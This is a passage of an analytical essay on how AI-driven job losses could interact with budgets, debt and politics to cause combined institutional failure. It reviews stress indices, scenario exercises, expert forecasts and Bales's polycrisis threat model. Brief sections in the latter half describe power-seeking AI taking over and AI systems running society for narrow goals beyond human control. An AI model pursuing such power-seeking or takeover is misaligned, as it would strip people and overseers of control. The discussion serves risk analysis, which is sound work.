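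In one respect, her findings make the index more relevant to AI. If automation was the main reason wages fell behind, more automation should push the index up, whatever Turchin thought the cause was.

The elite component is a bigger problem. Stachowiak and Pasek (2024), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, applied the model to Polish data and found that its equations could produce impossible results. In one version the elite made up 93 percent of the population in the 1990s, and in others its share was negative. With partial historical data, the index peaked around the fall of communism, but it declined slightly after 2010, when Polish politics was becoming more divided.

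A calculation for AI has the same problem. In the model, elite income per person, relative to GDP per head, is (1 − *λw*)/*e*, where *w* is the relative wage, *e* is the elite's share of the population and *λ* is the share of people who work. If *λ* is 0.5 and AI lowers *w* from 1 to 0.75, mass mobilisation rises by a third, but competition among elites falls by a fifth because they share a larger surplus. If debt also rises from 100 to 123 percent of GDP, the index rises by 31 percent, which seems reasonable.

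Then the elite starts to grow. With the settings that Stachowiak and Pasek took from Turchin's work, a relative wage of 0.75 adds 3.3 percent of the population to the elite every year. An elite that began at 10 percent would reach nearly 27 percent after five years, and because the formula multiplies by the elite's size twice, this growth alone would make the index seven times as large. The elite grows in the model even if AI is eliminating the jobs that make people part of it. The index may be useful for thinking about slow pressures, but for a sudden loss of office work its numbers depend mostly on the doubtful equation for elite growth.

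Other critics object to the whole project. The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Fireside Friday* (2021), points out that Turchin trained as a zoologist and developed his methods on Mexican bean beetles. Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* calls the idea of elite overproduction "conceptually confused and empirically false". Turchin, in *on testing theories in history*, replied that the idea had done well in tests on modern and historical societies, and that he wasn't attacking historians. The shortage of independent tests counts against the model, though Turchin's training in zoology does not.

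Another problem is that the near term covers only about five years, while Turchin and Korotayev regard ten years as the shortest sensible period for a forecast of this kind.

### Diagrams and scenarios

When nobody can estimate the numbers, a modeller can still draw the links in a causal-loop diagram. Each arrow has a plus sign if the two variables it connects move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs reinforces a change, and one with an odd number balances it. The three-variable example would have three reinforcing loops: one between jobs and politics, one between budgets and politics, and one through all three. Such a diagram helps people notice links they had forgotten, but it doesn't show whether the loops are harmless or explosive.

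A budget deadlock also depends on what each party expects the others to do. Scenario bundle analysis, which Amos Perlmutter developed with the game theorist Reinhard Selten, is meant for this kind of problem. Experts list the people and groups involved, what each wants and fears, and what each could do. They then draw a tree of moves and replies, and work backwards from the end to find each side's best choice. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) describes a more formal version that software can check for contradictions. The experts only rank the outcomes, so they don't have to invent a precise probability that a coalition will collapse, but a treasury can't use the result to estimate how likely the collapse is.

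The IMF's scenario exercise in December 2025 covered more of the loop than any of the other methods. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts split into six groups (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*). Every group had to assume that by the early 2030s AI would be able to do most mental and physical work. The exercise used two scenarios, which differed in how fast the world would adopt AI.

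In the slower scenario, regulation, public hostility and a shortage of infrastructure hold AI back, and in 2027 investors start to doubt that it will earn enough. In the faster scenario, AI spreads with few limits and some firms employ almost nobody. The groups expected both scenarios to bring higher productivity, lower revenue from wage taxes and more demand for benefits. They thought job losses in the faster one could cause enough missed loan payments to strain banks. The groups gave no probabilities, and the IMF presents the results as a way to prepare for several futures.

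The exercise had two rounds. In the first, governments kept their existing policies. In the second, they responded in ways the participants thought likely or important. Neither round included governments that tried to respond and couldn't. Barhoumi and colleagues call the ability of governments to adapt a "binding constraint". They also mention political resistance, but mainly as something that slows AI down. A third round with a deadlocked parliament would have taken little extra work, and it would have tested the part of the loop that economists know least about.

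| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-based labour model | Job moves between occupations, an automation scenario | Unemployment by occupation over time | No large AI shock to check it against |
| Stock-flow model | Full accounts, assumptions about spending | Income, debt and spending that add up | Godley's warning was right but early |
| Political stress index | Wages, elites, age, debt, distrust | One number for each year | One good forecast of unrest; poor results in two later studies |
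| Scenario bundle | Experts' lists of aims, fears and options | A tree of moves and replies | No count of hits and misses |
| IMF exercise | About 45 experts, two scenarios | Lists of risks and policies | Too recent, and not a forecast |
| PDI stress test | An assumed unemployment rate | Losses in dollars | Too recent; share prices look too pessimistic |

### Why nobody can estimate the whole loop

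The next step would be to replace the invented numbers with real ones. Researchers have measured many of the links, but only one at a time, in different countries and decades. A model that combined the European and British estimates would assume that American programmers in 2028 will react to AI as Europeans reacted to robots, and to benefit cuts as Britons did.

Even good estimates can mislead when combined in one model, because most studies measure the total effect of one variable on another, not just the direct effect. In the invented three-variable example, a lasting one-unit rise in labour stress raises political stress by 0.6 through the direct link, but by 1.7 once the budget's effect is included. A study comparing places over many years might well measure something close to 1.7. If a modeller used that figure for the direct link and kept the budget link as well, the model would count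 the budget's effect twice, and its values would grow without limit.

The studies of robots and Chinese imports compared places, so their results also leave out anything that affected the whole country equally, such as interest rate cuts and national elections. The local estimates could therefore be too high or too low for a shock that hits everywhere at once.

Waiting for more data would be of limited help, because similar early data can precede very different outcomes. Labour stress after five periods is 2.19 if the links are 10 percent weaker than in the example, 2.26 if they are as given, and 2.34 if they are 10 percent stronger. No labour survey could reliably tell these values apart, yet the final levels in the three cases are 3.8, 6.2 and 61. Similarly, the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues start from the same point in mid-2026, and almost all the difference between them appears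 after 2027.

Past crises can't settle the matter either. Even the small model has eight numbers to estimate, twice as many as the four main historical cases described earlier. Larger collections of cases include very different societies. According to Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, one study of 168 crises, some of them prehistoric, found that their consequences were largely uncorrelated and that there was no typical crisis. This is some evidence against the assumption that when one institution fails, the others usually fail too.

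Such collections also depend on how researchers handle missing records. *Nature* retracted a well-known 2019 study based on the largest historical database in the field after critics showed that it had treated missing records as evidence of absence. How researchers categorize events can be just as much of a problem. *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (2026) notes that most societies in trouble went through a fundamental political change and didn't vanish, so a list of "collapses" may include events that have little in common with a government failing to pay pensions.

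To study rare outbreaks of political instability, Goldstone and colleagues matched each one with a random selection of quiet cases and looked for what distinguished them. Their best-known warning sign was a partly democratic system split into hostile factions. But *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) built a similar model with different data and found that a simpler measure of political competition worked better, so even a respected result may not carry over. Turchin and Hoyer (2023), in *Empirically Testing and Refining Structural Demographic Theory*, say that attempts to predict rebellions and civil wars from large datasets without any theory have failed, though they are promoting their own alternative.

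### Data and early-warning signs

The most useful new data would follow the same people through several links in the loop, extending what Fetzer did for benefit cuts and votes. It could connect a person's occupation and their employer's use of AI with their pay, taxes, benefits, loan payments and answers to a political survey. The Danish chatbot study shows that part of this is possible. Privacy is the main obstacle, especially for the political questions.

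Barhoumi and colleagues want governments to track AI use, prices and investment almost in real time, and to find out how much banks have lent to industries that AI could disrupt. Each link in the loop also has its own signs to watch.

| Link | What to watch | What would be worrying |
|---|---|---|
| AI to jobs | Hiring rates and the time displaced workers take to find a job | Searches get longer while output grows |
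| Jobs to budgets | Income tax withheld from pay, compared with GDP | Receipts fall behind although there is no recession |
| Jobs to debts | Missed payments by people with good credit | The rise is concentrated in exposed occupations |
| Budgets to politics | Party support among people whose benefits have ended | It shifts much more than among people still receiving them |
| Politics to jobs | Weeks between a rise in unemployment and the first extra payment | The wait gets longer with each budget dispute |
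| Politics to borrowing costs | Government bond rates around budget deadlines | Rates jump by more each time |

The last three rows are probably the most informative, because they could show the loop strengthening before it has much effect on unemployment. But measuring them requires better records than most governments keep. For example, hardly anybody publishes how long displaced people wait for emergency support.

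Financial markets might give an earlier signal. If investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, real interest rates should rise in advance, which would increase borrowing costs for indebted governments. Barhoumi and colleagues report little sign of this so far.

A more general warning sign, drawn from ecology and physics, is that a system close to its limit recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so each month looks more like the last and the swings get larger. In a simple version with one variable, raising the share of stress that survives each period from 0.5 to 0.95 makes its variance about eight times as large, which should be visible. Telling 0.95 from 1 is far harder. By a standard rule of thumb, it takes about 150 observations, or about 13 years of monthly data.

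Ukrainian researchers looked for such a pattern in surveys that asked people which of 19 things they feared, from unemployment to a coup. *Dynamic and Thermodynamic Models of Adaptation* (2021) reports that tension, as measured from the answers, rose for several years before the violence of 2013–14. But an earlier pilot study, *Using Correlation Adaptometry Method in Assessing Societal Stress* (2012), interpreted similar changes as a reaction to new governments. Data from one country and one uprising can't show how often fears rise together without unrest following. The 2021 paper describes reliable measurement before a crisis as an unsolved problem.

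False alarms would be common even with a good indicator, because joint failures are rare. Suppose a joint failure follows one year in a hundred, and an indicator gives a warning in 90% of those years but also in 10% of the others. Only about one warning in twelve would be correct. Such a warning would be a poor reason to impose emergency rule or close the banks, but it could still justify checking that the benefits agency's computers can handle twice as many claims.

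## How likely a combined failure is, and when it would be a catastrophe

Forecasters have made numerical estimates for several parts of the loop, including job losses and the decline of democracies. These estimates are hard to combine because the parts affect one another. Argentina and Greece each went through a combined failure and recovered, but some researchers think AI could push societies into a decline they never recover from.

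### Forecasts of jobs and democracy

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). On average, the economists gave a 14 percent chance to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that case, the median economist expected US unemployment to be 6 percent in 2030, compared with 5 percent when considering all possibilities.

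The survey also asked about participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which falls when people stop looking. It was 62.6 percent in early 2025. The median economist expected 61 percent by 2030, or about 59 percent with rapid progress. But when Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges, the combined forecast gave a one-in-ten chance of a figure below 56.9 percent. The labour force would then be about 9 percent smaller, relative to the adult population, than in early 2025. The forecast includes people who leave for other reasons, such as retirement. Its range is also wide partly because the economists disagreed, but they didn't treat the chance of a very large shock as negligible.

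The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, adds in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), that some economists mentioned "societal unrest or collapse" as an extreme outcome but gave no probability for it.

Forecasters in the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on Metaculus, a public prediction website, expect most of the job losses to come after 2030, with US employment 0.5 percent lower in 2030 and 4 percent lower in 2035. They also expect government benefits to keep pace with poorer households' basic needs, so they seem to think an important safeguard will hold.

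The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) index used in the survey classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian now. The other eight include the United States, Germany, Japan and India. The median expert expected about two of the ten to be authoritarian in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, though, the median expert saw a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by then, and a 5 percent chance that three or more would.

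If the eight countries faced equal and unrelated risks, a 25 percent chance of losing at least two would imply a risk of about 12 percent for each country by 2040, or 0.9 percent a year. That is more than twice the upper limit of 0.4 percent a year calculated earlier from richer democracies between 1950 and 1990. Either rapid AI progress would create a danger those democracies never faced, or the experts are too pessimistic. At 12 percent each, the chance of losing three or more would be about 6 percent. This is close to the experts' answer, so they don't seem to expect one country's fall to bring down others.

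EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) supports the view that established democracies are hard to overturn. It describes full democracies as extremely stable and finds that the worldwide decline in democracy levelled off in 2025. However, it reports that US democracy has deteriorated since January 2025.

### How earlier forecasts did

Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. In December 2024, the median prediction of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on a hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, and it reached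 94 percent by September. Superforecasters underestimated AI the most, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

A few forecasts predicted faster AI progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a scenario in which AI advances from automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. They found that progress on its measurable predictions had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later revised that figure to about 75 percent.

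Todd also notes that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So the record is a reason to raise the 14 percent chance that economists gave rapid progress before March 2026, but a much weaker reason to raise forecasts of job losses. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to it. They disagreed less about how soon such AI would arrive.

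In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel rated AI's likely importance in 2040 higher than it had nine months before, and superforecasters raised their ratings about twice as much as experts did. Respondents also predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete four times out of five by the end of 2026. Their median answers were between three and four hours, and before the survey closed, a new model had already passed three hours.

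AI might eventually help estimate the risk of the whole loop. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But estimating the loop's risk requires conditional forecasts, such as how likely a budget deadlock is if a tenth of workers lose their jobs, and the paper lists these among the remaining challenges.

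### A chain of steps or a common cause

A sceptic can object that too many things have to go wrong. Oxford Economics' *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026) calls mass job destruction improbable because AI would have to raise productivity enormously and mainly replace workers instead of helping them. A combined institutional failure would also require failures in spending, tax revenue, government borrowing, legislation and the delivery of benefits.

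In an invented example, each of those five failures has a 30 percent chance. If they are unrelated, the chance that all five happen is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24 percent.

But fast displacement would make all of them more likely. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of fast displacement, and that it raises the chance of each failure to 70 percent. For each failure to keep its average of 30 percent, its chance without fast displacement must be about 25.6 percent. The chance of all five is then

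0.1 × 0.7⁵ + 0.9 × 0.256⁵ ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percent.

This is about seven times as high, although no single failure is more likely on average. Nearly all of the risk comes from the one case in ten where displacement is fast. The result depends heavily on how strongly fast displacement affects each step.

| Chance of each failure if displacement is fast | Chance of each failure otherwise | Chance of all five |
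|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 30 percent | 0.24 percent |
| 50 percent | 27.8 percent | 0.46 percent |
| 70 percent | 25.6 percent | 1.8 percent |
| 90 percent | 23.3 percent | 6.0 percent |

A common cause can also make one of the failures less likely. The emergency of March 2020, for example, made deadlock less likely by briefly uniting Congress. If fast displacement lowered the chance of deadlock to 10 percent and raised the chance of each of the other four failures to 70 percent, the joint chance would be 0.36 percent. Whether a labour shock unites or divides legislators therefore affects the joint chance more than most of the other links do.

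Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can mislead too, because almost any event looks improbable if one divides its causes into enough steps. The result also covers only one route to a combined failure. An investment bust could start a similar crisis by damaging banks before many people lose their jobs.

The institute's surveys give some support to the common-cause reply. The median expert expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 with rapid AI progress, and $46 billion with slow progress. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, which could affect budgets, courts and benefits agencies. But the economists' forecast of unemployment rose by only one percentage point in the rapid scenario. If they are right, rapid progress in AI's abilities need not bring the fast displacement the example assumes.

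### Bales's polycrisis model

The probabilities so far are for institutions failing. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) asks whether interacting harms could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship would both qualify.

Bales starts from a fairly ordinary world. Many governments and companies share power, people can still follow the pace of change, and no AI system pursues its goals without limit. He then makes three claims:

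- AI will cause several distinct harms.
- These harms will interact, making the total much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The total will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, or to be one.

Besides unemployment and lower wages, the harms on his list are cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents and the concentration of wealth and power.

He supports the second claim by arguing that some harms weaken society's ability to respond to the rest. He describes four ways this could happen.

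Bales describes how unemployment and inequality could undermine the social contract. People who can't get into the elite would try to overthrow it, with support from others who feel left out, and the conflict would weaken the state. This account draws partly on Turchin's theory, which did poorly when Georgescu tested it on the modern United States.

Responding to AI's harms could also exhaust society's resources. Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks, and computers at some American unemployment offices crashed from overload in April 2020. A long series of disasters can leave people too tired or defeatist to use the resources they have.

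Elites might fail to act because they are protected from the consequences. Someone who can pay for a private hospital suffers less when the public one shuts down, so the people with the most power may have the least reason to fix it. This seems more likely if AI displaces workers slowly than in a stock market crash, when rich people lose money too.

Finally, disinformation could leave people unable to agree on what is wrong. Bales cites studies in which AI-written text was about as persuasive as human-written text. He also notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections so far.

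Bales sees three paths from a weakened society to existential catastrophe. In one, a few people, companies or countries gain most of AI's benefits and use surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep power indefinitely. In another, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse lose out to competitors. AI systems then run most of society for narrow interests, or to maximise something measurable such as GDP, and people cannot take back control. In the third, power-seeking AI takes over, which would be easier if people had already given AI systems a lot of power and could not organise resistance.

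The path through concentrated power seems to need a strong state, but the crisis is supposed to weaken states. Bales answers that some states could grow stronger while others decline, or that a weak government could fall to a coup whose leaders then build a strong one. Either is possible, but each adds a step. The other two paths require far more capable AI than a budget crisis would. Bales drops his assumptions about an ordinary world at this stage of the argument, because they describe only how the process begins.

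Bales argues that a combined failure is plausible but doesn't estimate its probability. He compares his approach to NASA's, which studies how a space mission could fail without claiming that it will. He also sets AI's benefits aside to examine the worst cases. This is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but it leaves out many of the balancing loops. AI could strengthen cyber defence or make governments more capable, and a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation. Bales acknowledges these possibilities. His paper gives a reason to investigate the risk but offers little help in estimating it.

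### Decline without a sudden collapse

Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones in *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), which Bales calls complementary to his own work. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative one builds up through smaller disruptions that wear down society's resilience, until a shock that society could once have survived causes a collapse. The second type resembles the slow pressures and sudden overload in Homer-Dixon's framework. She illustrates it with a picture of the world in 2040 that Bales describes as knowingly speculative.

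*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes the danger that people could lose influence while institutions keep running smoothly. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and AI could weaken that need by taking over those roles. The legislature might still pass every budget on time, so this loss of influence would not count as institutional failure by the definition used here.

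This possibility complicates one remedy for strained budgets, which is to replace taxes on wages with taxes on AI profits. A government that does this can keep paying benefits, but it relies less on its citizens' work and more on a few companies. Citizens would still have their votes, so the danger would be greatest if those companies could also influence elections or block laws they disliked.

Carvalho describes a more extreme concentration of power, in which governments desperate for growth give AI companies special legal treatment that helps them buy up businesses in energy, logistics and other industries. The companies become part of the national security state and can punish a foreign country by cutting off its access to AI. People also learn fewer skills because they can't compete with AI, so their productivity collapses and GDP could shrink dramatically.

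Carvalho calls this a tail risk, and it depends on AI matching people across most mental work. Economic concentration also depends on advanced AI staying expensive or hard to copy. If many suppliers could offer similar models cheaply, no company could coerce a country in this way. Carvalho recommends competition policy as one of the main safeguards.

### From a severe crisis to permanent loss

Even strong evidence that institutions could fail together would not show that the damage would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step towards an existential catastrophe needs its own evidence. They distinguish extinction, a collapse that civilisation can't recover from, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A financial collapse or a regional war is none of these if people survive and can rebuild, even with different institutions.

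| Outcome | Threshold | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronised failure | Several institutions stop doing their core job in the same period | Argentina, 2001–02 |
| Lasting national breakdown | A core institution does not recover for years | German democracy after 1933 |
| Global catastrophe | More than a tenth of all people die within five years | None in the past century |
| Existential catastrophe | Humanity permanently loses its long-term potential | None |

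The Forecasting Research Institute defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe a 1 percent chance by 2030 if AI progress is rapid, and 0.08 percent if it is slow. These figures also cover causes such as weapons, so they aren't estimates for the loop. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the world's population, so a crisis could do enormous harm and still fall well short of the institute's threshold.

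History partly supports the objection that societies usually recover. According to Wikipedia's *Democratic backsliding*, more than half of all moves towards autocracy between 1900 and 2023 soon led to a return towards democracy. But The Caravel's *Report Paints a Sobering Picture for the Future of Democracy* cites V-Dem figures on 27 countries that were democracies when they began moving towards autocracy. Only nine were still democracies at the end of 2024. Both findings can be right, because many countries lose their democracy before they regain it, and some of the other 18 may yet do so. EIU finds that authoritarian states, like full democracies, are very stable, so the decline is much easier to stop early.

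A slow recovery is still very different from a permanent loss, which would require something to keep the chance of recovery close to zero for a very long time. Suppose an authoritarian government has a 2 percent chance of falling each year. It has an even chance of lasting 34 years, but less than a 2 percent chance of lasting 200. If AI surveillance cut the yearly chance of falling to 0.2 percent, the chance of lasting 200 years would rise to 67 percent.

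AI could conceivably make rulers less dependent on other people's cooperation. Past rulers needed soldiers who would obey them and workers who would turn up, and both could refuse. A ruler with autonomous weapons and automated factories would need far fewer of them. But a government that relies on AI also needs imported chips, power stations and the engineers who maintain them, which gives other people some power over it. Job losses and budget deadlocks alone would not end that dependence by the early 2030s.

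Recovery can also depend on help from outside. West Germany became a democracy only after foreign armies had defeated the Nazi regime, and tens of millions of people had died by then. If all the large democracies failed together, none would be left to help the others recover. But the median expert in the institute's survey gave a 5 percent chance that even three of the eight would become authoritarian by 2040 with rapid AI progress.
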